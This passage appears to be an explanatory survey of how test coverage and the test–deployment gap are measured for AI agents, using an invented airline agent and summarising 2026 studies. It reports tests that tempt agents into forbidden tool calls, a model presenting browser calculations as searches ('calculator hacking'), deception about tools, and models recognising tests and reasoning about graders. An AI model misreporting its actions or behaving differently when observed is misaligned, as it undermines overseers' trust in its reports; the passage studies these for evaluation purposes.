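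The same description can serve both uses. Bensalem and colleagues want a running agent to check whether it is inside its domain and, if it is not, to operate with less freedom or hand over to a person. The airline could turn its "exclude" line into such a check, so that a child with a cancelled flight reaches a member of staff. This is harder than testing, because a tester can specify that the traveller is a child by writing "child_alone" in the case, while the running system has to infer it from a booking record that may be wrong and a few typed messages.

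## Coverage measures for AI agents

The airline's specification allows 324 combinations of attributes, so its testers could measure coverage as vehicle engineers do, by counting the combinations they have tested. Most agent developers have no such list. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and practitioners decide project by project. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring coverage against material that developers already have, such as workflow definitions, written instructions and source code.

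### Agents, tools and handovers

Many products divide work among several agents. Kahani and Bagherzadeh, in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn the definition of such a workflow into a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. An edge can mean that an agent may call a tool (allowed access), must not call it (restricted access), or may hand the conversation to another agent (delegation). Every edge, and every agent that a conversation can reach, becomes an obligation that at least one test must witness. They calculate coverage separately for each type of obligation.

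The main example is a small airline service that OpenAI publishes with its software kit for building agents. A triage agent receives every customer and has no tools. An FAQ agent may use a tool that looks up answers, and a seat-booking agent may use a tool that changes seats.

| Type | Obligations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Triage, FAQ, seat booking | 3 |
| Allowed access | FAQ agent to lookup tool, seat-booking agent to seat tool | 2 |
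| Restricted access | Triage agent to both tools, FAQ agent to seat tool, seat-booking agent to lookup tool | 4 |
| Delegation | From triage to each of the other agents, and back | 4 |
| Total | | 13 |

Two ordinary conversations could cover nine of the 13, leaving only the four restrictions. In the first, a customer asks about baggage, and the triage agent hands the customer to the FAQ agent, which looks up the answer and hands the customer back. In the second, a customer asks for another seat, and the triage agent hands the customer to the seat-booking agent, which changes the seat and hands the customer back.

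### Testing a prohibition

The FAQ agent didn't call the seat tool in either conversation, but it had no reason to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as tested only if there is evidence that it came into play, such as a rejection by the software, a recorded refusal or a recorded attempt. If the absence of a forbidden call were enough, a customer who typed "hello" would test every restriction. Restrictions make up 248 of the 403 obligations in the ten workflows they studied, so one greeting to each workflow would give at least 61.5 per cent coverage.

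To produce this evidence, a language model writes a message that tempts an agent to use a forbidden tool without naming it. A dummy version of the tool records any call and returns a refusal. In the experiments, an obligation of this type counts as witnessed only if the targeted agent attempts the call, so a high count for this type is a bad result.

This is narrower than the definition, which also accepts a refusal. An agent that recognised the temptation and declined gets the same result as one that received a clumsy message and never considered using the tool. The airline example scored 0 of 4 even though an agent attempted a forbidden call. One message was meant to lure the seat-booking agent to the lookup tool, but the triage agent tried to use it instead. The triage agent isn't allowed to use that tool either, but its attempt didn't count because the message targeted the seat-booking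 agent.

### Ten workflows, 403 obligations

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the method once on ten workflows built with OpenAI's kit, using simulated tools. GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents and wrote the test messages. It had up to five attempts at each obligation and received feedback after each attempt on what the agents had done.

| Type | Obligations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed access | 65 | Tests witnessed 45 (69%) |
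| Delegation | 41 | Tests witnessed 31 (76%) |
| Restricted access | 248 | Agents attempted 23 forbidden calls (9%) |

The other 49 obligations are agents. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for allowed access and 36 of 48 for delegation, but only the figures in the table add up to 403.)

The tests reached all seven allowed tools in the four smallest workflows, where each tool was at most one handover away from the first agent. Most of the misses were either tools behind longer chains of handovers or "tools" that were really handovers, which the test software could not call as tools. Many of these handovers were in one investment workflow, where coverage was only 13 of 24. No test could have covered them, so 100 per cent coverage was impossible. Six of the ten workflows produced at least one forbidden call.

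Because the program rewrites a message until it works, the successful wording may be unusual. In one workflow, an assistant is supposed to transfer customers to a Spanish-speaking colleague if they prefer Spanish. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. The fourth suggested connecting the customer with "someone who can assist in Spanish", and the assistant made the transfer. That edge counts as covered, although many customers who want Spanish would never reach the colleague.

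Tests can also reach full structural coverage without checking whether the agents do their work correctly. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes wrote a plausible answer based on it. The test still passed because the agent had called the tool, had not crashed and had not shown the customer a raw error message. Similarly, one successful seat change covers the seat tool, so further tests with an occupied seat or somebody else's booking would not raise the score.

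The total number of obligations depends on what the developer declares. If the definition neither allows nor restricts a pair of agent and tool, the pair creates no obligation, and a type with no obligations counts as fully covered. Deleting the four restrictions from the airline example would raise the score of the two ordinary conversations from 9 of 13 to 9 of 9.

### Five dimensions in one figure

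*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a framework for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change. The framework measures coverage in five dimensions, which the table illustrates with invented results for the airline.

| Dimension | Calculation | Airline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | 4 / 4 | 1.00 |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions observed / estimated number | 60 / 80 | 0.75 |
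| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states observed | s = 200, λ = 100 | 0.86 |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried / all extreme values | 9 / 10 | 0.90 |
| Models | Language models tested / models the agent should support | 1 / 4 | 0.25 |

The overall score is the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product:

(1.00 × 0.75 × 0.86 × 0.90 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.68.

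An ordinary average of the five scores would be 0.75. Bhardwaj prefers the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance, and a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero. But readers can't tell from 0.68 that the airline has tested only one of four models, since five scores of 0.68 would give the same result. Performance measures raise a similar problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score because an average could hide the fact that an agent behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. For coverage, the simplest remedy is to publish all five scores.

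An outsider could count the tools from the agent's configuration. Boundaries are also easy to count when a parameter has numerical limits, but for text parameters somebody has to choose "representative extremes". The developer chooses which models to list. If the airline decided to support only the model it has tested, the overall score would rise from 0.68 to 0.90 without any new tests.

Nobody can count the possible decision paths of an open-ended agent, so Bhardwaj suggests estimating them with the Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If testers observe d distinct paths, of which f₁ appear exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

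d + f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example, 20 of the 60 paths appeared once and 10 appeared twice, so the estimated total is 60 + 400/20 = 80 paths. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 83 and coverage falls from 75 to 73 per cent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such dips can happen.

More seriously, narrow testing can produce a high score. Suppose the airline runs a single seat-change request 1,000 times and observes five paths, one of them exactly twice and the others more often. The estimated total is then five, so path coverage is 100 per cent. The formula estimates how many more paths the same kind of test would find, so it gives little information about requests that nobody has tried.

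The constant λ in the score for states is the number of distinct states that testers expect from this kind of agent. They estimate it from earlier test runs, which Bhardwaj concedes is circular. If the airline set λ to 400 instead of 100, the score for states would fall to 0.39 and the overall score to 0.58. An outsider with the logs can redo the calculation but has no independent way to check λ.

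Bhardwaj expects test suites with higher coverage to find more faults, as in conventional software. The experiment cited in support reports the tokens, cost and response times of 5,250 runs, but no coverage scores to compare with the number of faults found, so the link remains a conjecture for these five dimensions.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) divides the number of distinct sequences of two to six tool calls in the tests by the total number of such sequences, counting repeats. This requires no estimate of how many sequences are possible, but it measures variety more than coverage, since a suite with one task and no repeated sequence would score 100 per cent. Agents scored 5 to 80 per cent lower on the paper's more varied tasks than on an existing benchmark. The new tasks were also meant to be harder, so variety may explain only part of the drop.

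### Written instructions as the list

Another possible list comes from the text that tells an agent what to do. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) study "skills", reusable documents of instructions for agents. A language model rewrote the instructions as rules of the form "when [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]", and people corrected the results. For instance, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use formulas. A run covers this rule if the agent adds calculated values, whether or not it uses formulas.

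The 202 skills in Tan and colleagues' study produced 4,283 rules. The study tested five combinations of agent software and language model, each attempting the same 87 tasks three times. Average coverage ranged from 39 to 46 per cent of the rules across the combinations. Within each combination, successful runs covered more rules than unsuccessful ones, but a combination's success rate was a poor predictor of its coverage. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53 per cent of the tasks and covered 39 per cent of the rules, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33 per cent of the tasks and covered 44 per cent of the rules.

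This measure is the closest in this section to coverage of a domain, because every rule begins with a condition. But the list, like a taxonomy, contains only the conditions its author thought to mention.

Publishing the rules would set the denominator for coverage, but someone still has to decide which rules a run has covered. Two people agreed on this in 98 per cent of a sample of 359 cases. The language model that did the full count agreed with the human labels in 89 per cent.

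Coverage results can differ considerably depending on which model is the judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) measured what share of an airline's policy rules are challenged by the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It counted a rule as challenged only if at least three tasks would violate it. The share was 31 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46 per cent with GPT-5.4.

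### The code around the model

An agent also contains a lot of ordinary software, called the harness, which passes the language model's output to tools, manages the agent's memory and enforces limits. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly the developers of ten popular open-source agents test this software. They focused on code that depends on the language model's output, which made up 22 per cent of the lines on average. To see whether the tests would detect mistakes, they also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code and checks whether any test fails.

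| Code that depends on the model's output | Average | RD-Agent (lowest) | Kimi Code (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that the tests run | 44% | 5% | 93% |
| Branches that the tests run | 41% | 7% | 83% |
| Planted faults that the tests detect | 34% | 4% | 71% |

Xiong and colleagues then looked at 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome at 26 per cent of them, some outcomes at 25 per cent, and none at the remaining half. The share of decisions that were fully tested was highest for tool calls, which usually have a fixed format (38 per cent), and lowest for coordinating an agent's steps (14 per cent). Coordination decisions are probably harder to test because they depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes their possible inputs hard to list. The possible wordings of customers' messages are similarly hard to list in the airline's specification.

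Xiong and colleagues built a program that generates tests for the untested code, and these tests revealed 122 faults in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. One fault could cause a browser agent to write a secret access token into its saved history, although the software was supposed to remove the token.

Code has the most stable denominator of all, since anyone with the source can count lines and branches. (The part that depends on the model's output is less clear-cut, because a separate analysis program has to identify it.)

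Tests of a harness usually replace the language model with prepared responses. This makes the tests fast and repeatable, but they could run every branch of the harness without the model ever reading a customer's message. The model also makes many decisions that would be branches in conventional software. A refund rule that was an "if" statement in an older booking system might be a sentence in the agent's instructions, which branch coverage doesn't include.

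### Unsafe cases that a model invents

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for what existing safety benchmarks leave out. They audited three benchmarks for agents that use tools, with four environments from each, such as email and travel. The audit has three steps:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a safety rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce these rules to a short list.
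2. A language model works out which sequences of tool calls a user might set off and how each could go wrong. It then writes 500 new test cases.
3. The agent receives the rules one at a time, and the cases that become safe drop out. The share that remains unsafe after the last rule is the "uncovered rate".

On this reasoning, a benchmark has not covered a failure if the lessons from the benchmark's cases don't prevent that failure. In one such failure, the user wants an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different one.

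Averaged over the 12 environments, the uncovered rate was 45 per cent for an agent based on GPT-4o mini, 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks have gaps, but much weaker evidence of their size. The figures for one environment show this, since the benchmark is the same in every row.

| Audit of the email environment in Agent-SafetyBench | Uncovered rate |
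|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as the agent | 56% |
| The same, but with another language model judging safety | 46% |
| The same as the first row, but with cases from a simple request for unsafe situations | 32% |
| GPT-5 as the agent | 10% |

The uncovered rate depends on the agent, the judge and the program that wrote the cases, as well as on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate to its stronger safety training and its ability to apply the rules to new cases, neither of which makes the benchmark more complete.

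Chen and colleagues show that the uncovered rate rises as they use more of the generated cases, and then levels off. They do not claim to measure absolute completeness, because the possible unsafe interactions are unlimited. The rise is less informative than it seems, because it may only reflect the order in which the model wrote the cases. If the cases were in random order, the expected rate would be the same for 10 cases as for 100.

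### Three conversations and 324 combinations

These measures have different denominators, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Measure | What it counts | What an outsider needs to check the total |
|---|---|---|
| Structural criteria (Kahani and Bagherzadeh) | Agents, tool permissions, handovers | The workflow definition |
| AgentAssay (Bhardwaj) | Tools, paths, states, boundaries, models | The configuration, the logs, λ and the list of supported models |
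| Skill coverage (Tan and colleagues) | Written instructions | The instructions and the corrected list of rules |
| Harness tests (Xiong and colleagues) | Lines and branches of code | The source code and the analysis program |
| Benchmark audit (Chen and colleagues) | Unsafe cases that a model wrote | The generated cases, which are only a sample of an unlimited set |

None of them measures the share of deployment conditions that the tests have reached. The airline's agent, for example, has four tools and no declared restrictions or colleagues, so it has five structural obligations. Three conversations can cover them all: a seat change, a change of flight and a refund, each of which starts with finding the booking. Structural coverage and AgentAssay's score for tools are then both 100 per cent, but the conversations have reached only three of the 324 allowed combinations, or 0.9 per cent.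 All three customers could be polite adults asking about their own bookings, with every system working.

Conversely, one conversation for each of the 324 combinations might never run the code that handles a garbled response from the language model, as with the code for a car's broken sensor. Structural and code coverage help find untested parts of an agent, but they can't replace a list of conditions.

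An audit like Chen and colleagues' might well produce a conversation with an insistent stranger. Someone would have to record the value of each attribute in that conversation to count it towards the airline's 324 combinations, but calculating the uncovered rate doesn't require those values.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* lists coverage of "prompt and input distributions" among the measures that agents probably need. None of the measures above includes a distribution of real requests, so the airline's coverage scores would stay the same in the week of the storm.

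## Measuring the gap between tests and deployment

An agent that passes 95 per cent of its tests can do much worse with real customers for three reasons. The tests may leave out some conditions, such as group bookings. They may include a condition in the wrong proportion, as the airline's tests did with disrupted flights in the week of the storm. Or they may reproduce a condition inaccurately, for example with a simulated passenger who is more patient than a real one.

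All three are distribution gaps, but each needs a different repair: new tests, new weights or a better simulator. Someone who knows only the two overall failure rates can't tell which repair to make. With a list of conditions, the difference between the rates splits into three parts. With pᵢ and qᵢ again as condition i's shares of real use and of the tests, let fᵢ be the agent's failure rate under that condition in real use and gᵢ the rate that the tests measure. Then

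real rate − measured rate = Σ pᵢfᵢ (untested conditions) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)gᵢ (tested conditions) + Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ) (tested conditions).

The sums correspond to missing conditions, wrong proportions and unfaithful reproduction. These are invented figures for a stormy week:

| Condition | Share of tests | Share of real use | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 90% | 48% | 1% | 1% |
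| Disrupted flight | 10% | 48% | 41% | 46% |
| Group booking | 0% | 4% | Not tested | 50% |

The tests measure a failure rate of 5 per cent, but the real rate is 24.6 per cent. Missing conditions account for 2 percentage points of the difference, wrong proportions for 15.2 and unfaithful reproduction for 2.4. If the airline had a good forecast of the shares, it could calculate the 15.2 points before the week began. It would also know that group bookings could add at most 4 points. It could measure the last 2.4 points only after it had results from real conversations. The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel out, so a test set can give the right overall rate by luck.

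### Combinations that no test contains

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for missing conditions, now called set-difference combinatorial coverage. They wanted to compare a model's training data with the data it would meet later, but tests can take the place of training data. The formula comes from Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Let Dₜ be the set of all combinations of t values that occur in deployment, and Tₜ the set of those that occur in the tests. Then

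set-difference coverage = |Dₜ \ Tₜ| / |Dₜ|,

where Dₜ \ Tₜ contains the combinations in Dₜ that are not in Tₜ. Despite the name, a high value is bad. It is 0 if the tests contain every combination seen in deployment, and 1 if they contain none of them.

Here are four tests of the airline's agent and four real conversations, described by three of the attributes in its specification.

| | Request | Flight | Manner |
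|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Seat change | Normal | Clear |
| Test 2 | Flight change | Normal | Vague |
| Test 3 | Refund | Disrupted | Clear |
| Test 4 | Seat change | Disrupted | Clear |
| Conversation 1 | Seat change | Normal | Clear |
| Conversation 2 | Refund | Disrupted | Insistent |
| Conversation 3 | Refund | Normal | Clear |
| Conversation 4 | Flight change | Disrupted | Vague |

The conversations contain 11 different pairs of values, and the tests lack five of them: refund with insistent, disrupted with insistent, refund with normal, flight change with disrupted, and disrupted with vague. Set-difference coverage for pairs is therefore 5/11 (45 per cent). For single values it is 1/8 (13 per cent), because "insistent" is the only value the tests never use, and for triples it is 3/4 (75 per cent). Because the result depends on t, the number of values in each combination, a reported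 figure means little unless t is given too.

The same measure also gives the share of tested pairs that never occur in the conversations, which is four of ten (40 per cent). This is not necessarily a fault, since testers often include rare conditions on purpose.

Some pairs occur in neither set, such as an insistent customer who wants a seat change. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) give a similar example from driving in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST. A simulation may include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads under sunny ones, but never snow in sunshine. They therefore also calculate what share of all possible combinations the two sets cover together. The airline's three attributes allow 21 pairs, of which the tests and conversations together contain 15. The figure of 21 comes from the specification's list of values and can't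 be derived from the records alone.

The basic measure doesn't depend on how often a combination occurs. If conversation 2 happened 500 times, the result would still be 45 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues offer a variant that flags a combination if it occurs more than T times as often in one set as in the other. Suppose the airline compares 1,000 tests with 1,000 conversations from the week of the storm. A clear request about a disrupted flight appears in 70 of the tests and 350 of the conversations. With T = 3, the program flags this combination, because 350 is more than 3 × 70. The variant can therefore also detect wrong proportions, but someone has to choose T.

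Cody and colleagues tested whether the basic measure predicts errors. They trained a small neural network on upright handwritten digits and then gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and the image's region on a map that a second network learned from the images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in upright images missing from rotated ones | Pairs in rotated images missing from upright ones |
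|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy fell as the third column rose, which Cody and colleagues present as evidence for the measure. But the last column, which corresponds to "seen in deployment, absent from the tests", barely changed while accuracy dropped from 75 to 17 per cent. The measure was better at identifying difficult images within one rotation. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 per cent of the images whose pairs all occurred in the upright set, and 18 per cent of the others.

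Without the map region, the correlation with accuracy disappeared, because rotation hardly affects the other attributes. A low set difference is reassuring only if the attributes include whatever causes the failures. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that a combination that occurs only once in the training data may be too rare to influence a model. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and adding data did not always help.

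### Benchmarks and deployed agents

Measuring whether a benchmark has tasks in the wrong proportions requires a record of real use, which few benchmark developers have. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *REALCLAWBENCH* from logs of OpenClaw, software that lets an agent inspect files, run commands and build projects for a user. They turned 281 of the 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools into test tasks. For each task, they rebuilt the user's files, rewrote the request so that it made sense by itself, and wrote a program to check the result.

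They compared the mix of tasks in several benchmarks with the mix in the logs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 is the average of a category's two shares, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The measure is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. For the airline, it is 0.15 when the share of disrupted flights rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

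| Benchmark | Divergence from the 76,155 sessions | Divergence from 11,638 later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| WildClawBench | 0.283 | 0.336 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.335 | 0.402 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.640 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.922 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because none of the 281 tasks came from the later sessions. RealClawBench is about as far from its own source as the airline's tests were from the week of the storm, although a benchmark built from these logs should be the closest to them. Lv and colleagues also report divergences below 0.05 for task type and for the number of turns, tools and tool calls. These figures are presumably smaller because the categories are broader, so the distance, like coverage, depends on how someone divides up the tasks.

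All the sessions came from employees of one organisation. Lv and colleagues therefore present the results as a measure of how well benchmarks match one population, and say that a divergence of 1 does not make WebArena's tasks unrealistic. They also had to drop many sessions that depended on private services, passwords or graphical interfaces. A benchmark can match the logs closely in task type and number of tool calls and still lack these dependencies.

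How much a wrong mix of task types matters depends on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models tested, solved between 59 and 70 per cent of the tasks in each of five broad types. Its overall score would stay within that range for any mix of those types, provided its success rate within each type stayed the same. Gemma 4 31B solved 25 per cent of the file-creation tasks and 56 per cent of those that involved querying data or code, so its score could change far more.

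### Benchmarks and human work

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared benchmarks with a much broader reference, all paid work in the United States. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and had a language model assign a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills from O\*NET, a government database of 1,016 occupations. When two people checked 90 tasks, they and the model agreed on about 90 per cent of the assignments.

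Benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 per cent of American workers. Other fields that involve mostly digital work had very few:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5 per cent of the occupation classification and 85.4 per cent of the skill classification. These percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills, so Wang and colleagues apparently counted a whole job family, such as legal work, as covered if even one task fell into it.

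The study is good evidence that benchmarks neglect large parts of the economy. But it doesn't measure the gap between tests and deployment, because employment figures cover the jobs people do, not the tasks they give to agents. If programmers are the heaviest users of agents, a benchmark full of programming tasks could closely match real use even though it differs greatly from the labour market. The OpenClaw logs record actual use, but only in one workplace.

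### Red-team prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers also test whether models refuse harmful requests, a practice called red-teaming. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words in the prompts and by their meaning as represented by a neural network. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, but about 0.06 to the real queries.

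The benchmarks unsurprisingly differ from ordinary traffic, since most people don't ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. Kaur warns that the comparison shows only this difference. Real deployment also includes deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks could still closely resemble. To find out, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

A clean result on such a benchmark therefore supports no conclusion about deployment without a further assumption. Suppose a model responds harmfully only to one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the tests but almost all of real use. The model could pass every test and still respond harmfully to nearly every user. Kaur uses this extreme case to show that a larger sample from the wrong distribution puts no limit on the real failure rate.

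Similarity scores also give testers little help in closing the gap, because an average similarity of 0.06 doesn't show which prompts to add. A set difference identifies the missing pair, such as a refund for an insistent customer, so a tester can write a test for it.

### Weighting scenarios by use and risk

In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe what a representative evaluation of agents would have to estimate. They start with all the scenarios an agent could meet and the probability of each in deployment. They would score each scenario separately on reliability, robustness to attack, safety, social and ethical alignment, and "operational integrity", which includes recovering from faults and staying within a budget. An agent's trustworthiness is then its average on each of these five scores, with scenarios weighted by their probability in deployment.

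Since nobody can run every scenario, they estimate the averages from a weighted sample. Weights in proportion to real use give the ordinary average, and larger weights for dangerous scenarios give an assessment that emphasises risk. To choose the sample, they propose to maximise

α × coverage + β × risk + η × combinations of pressures − γ × redundancy.

The third term rewards scenarios in which several things go wrong at once. Qi and colleagues call the formula a design principle and do not specify the four weights, so two teams could follow it and choose very different tests.

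They also rate seven benchmarks on eight dimensions, such as coding, tool use and social context, and conclude that each benchmark covers an isolated part of the deployment context and leaves most of it untested. The ratings ("primary", "partial" or "minimal") rest on qualitative expert judgement, so outsiders can't recompute them as they can the airline's 5/11. The conclusion is still plausible, since a benchmark for repairing software is unlikely to test resistance to emotional blackmail.

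The demonstration uses 100 invented scenarios in a simulated office. It includes weights for severity but no data on how often such situations occur in real use. All 13 models tested improved after two safeguards were added, and two had no failures. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from deployment, 14 results without a failure on operational integrity would only have ruled out failure rates above about 19 per cent.

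### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a rival approach that needs no written list of conditions. Its Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, tests a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
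2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade the responses for each known kind. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

A random sample contains conditions in roughly their natural proportions, including conditions nobody has named. If the airline randomly sampled its past customer messages, families of nine who want different seats would appear about as often as they did in the full set, even though its specification omits party size.

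Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, among others. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, although their method included an update made after the model's release. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

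OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. That is impressive for such rare events, but a forecaster could also do well by assuming that the rates would not change. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with that assumption and with estimates from OpenAI's usual test set of prompts that had caused problems before.

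| Deployment Simulation compared with | Closer to the real rate, all categories | Closer where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| The previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |

Averaged over all 20 categories, the method scored no better than the "no change" forecast, so the experiment did not support one of the team's registered hypotheses. The method was most useful where behaviour changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning. Across several releases, it predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

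### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with its real behaviour there. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. They then kept the simulation the same and changed only the conversations, comparing GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from its own users with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

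Inaccurate simulation of deployment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that served real users, which they have since corrected. A written list of users' requests would not have revealed this difference.

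They also made forecasts from conversations that outsiders can obtain. WildChat is a public collection from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of its conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Without it, the average error for such behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. An outsider can therefore get a rough forecast for a chatbot, but WildChat has not been shown to work for agents.

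### Simulated tools and recognisable tests

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the new model may call a tool that the old one didn't, in which case the log contains no result to return. Letting an untested agent use the live tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used programming agents.

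The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. A second language model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

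This is strong evidence that the help made the tools more realistic, but GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and a better judge might notice more. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions using simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. If a model behaves better when observed, any test of it is unfaithful, however accurate the tools. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic as tests. For six groups of conventional evaluations, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent as tests, often relying on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

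The models also reasoned about oversight, for example about what a grader might want, in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.08 per cent of replayed ones. In the conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 0.8 to 76 per cent. None of these evaluations used customers generated from a specification like the airline's. Conversations with such customers might look more natural than an exam question, but this would need to be tested.

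### What replay cannot reach

Replay can only use situations that have already occurred. An airline about to launch its first agent has no agent conversations to replay, and records of chats with its staff would be an imperfect substitute. If the airline later adds a tool for travel vouchers, no old conversation will contain a customer's reply to a voucher offer. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence of robustness to large changes in what a model can do.

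The users may change too. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, and suggest using the most recent conversations. That helps with gradual change, but conversations from a calm month would contain few disrupted flights, however many the airline replayed. With a written specification, the airline could change the two "flight" lines and generate conversations about a storm before one happens.

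A third limit is that replay can miss rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in its experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more often and reweighting the results to correct for this. This requires someone to describe those kinds, which is part of the specification work that replay was supposed to avoid.

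The method also simulates only one response at a time. If the new agent offers Maria a voucher where the old one offered cash, the replay ends before she can object. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials concerned ChatGPT, and an agent that changes bookings may need several turns to make a serious mistake.

### Tools that report what they have not done

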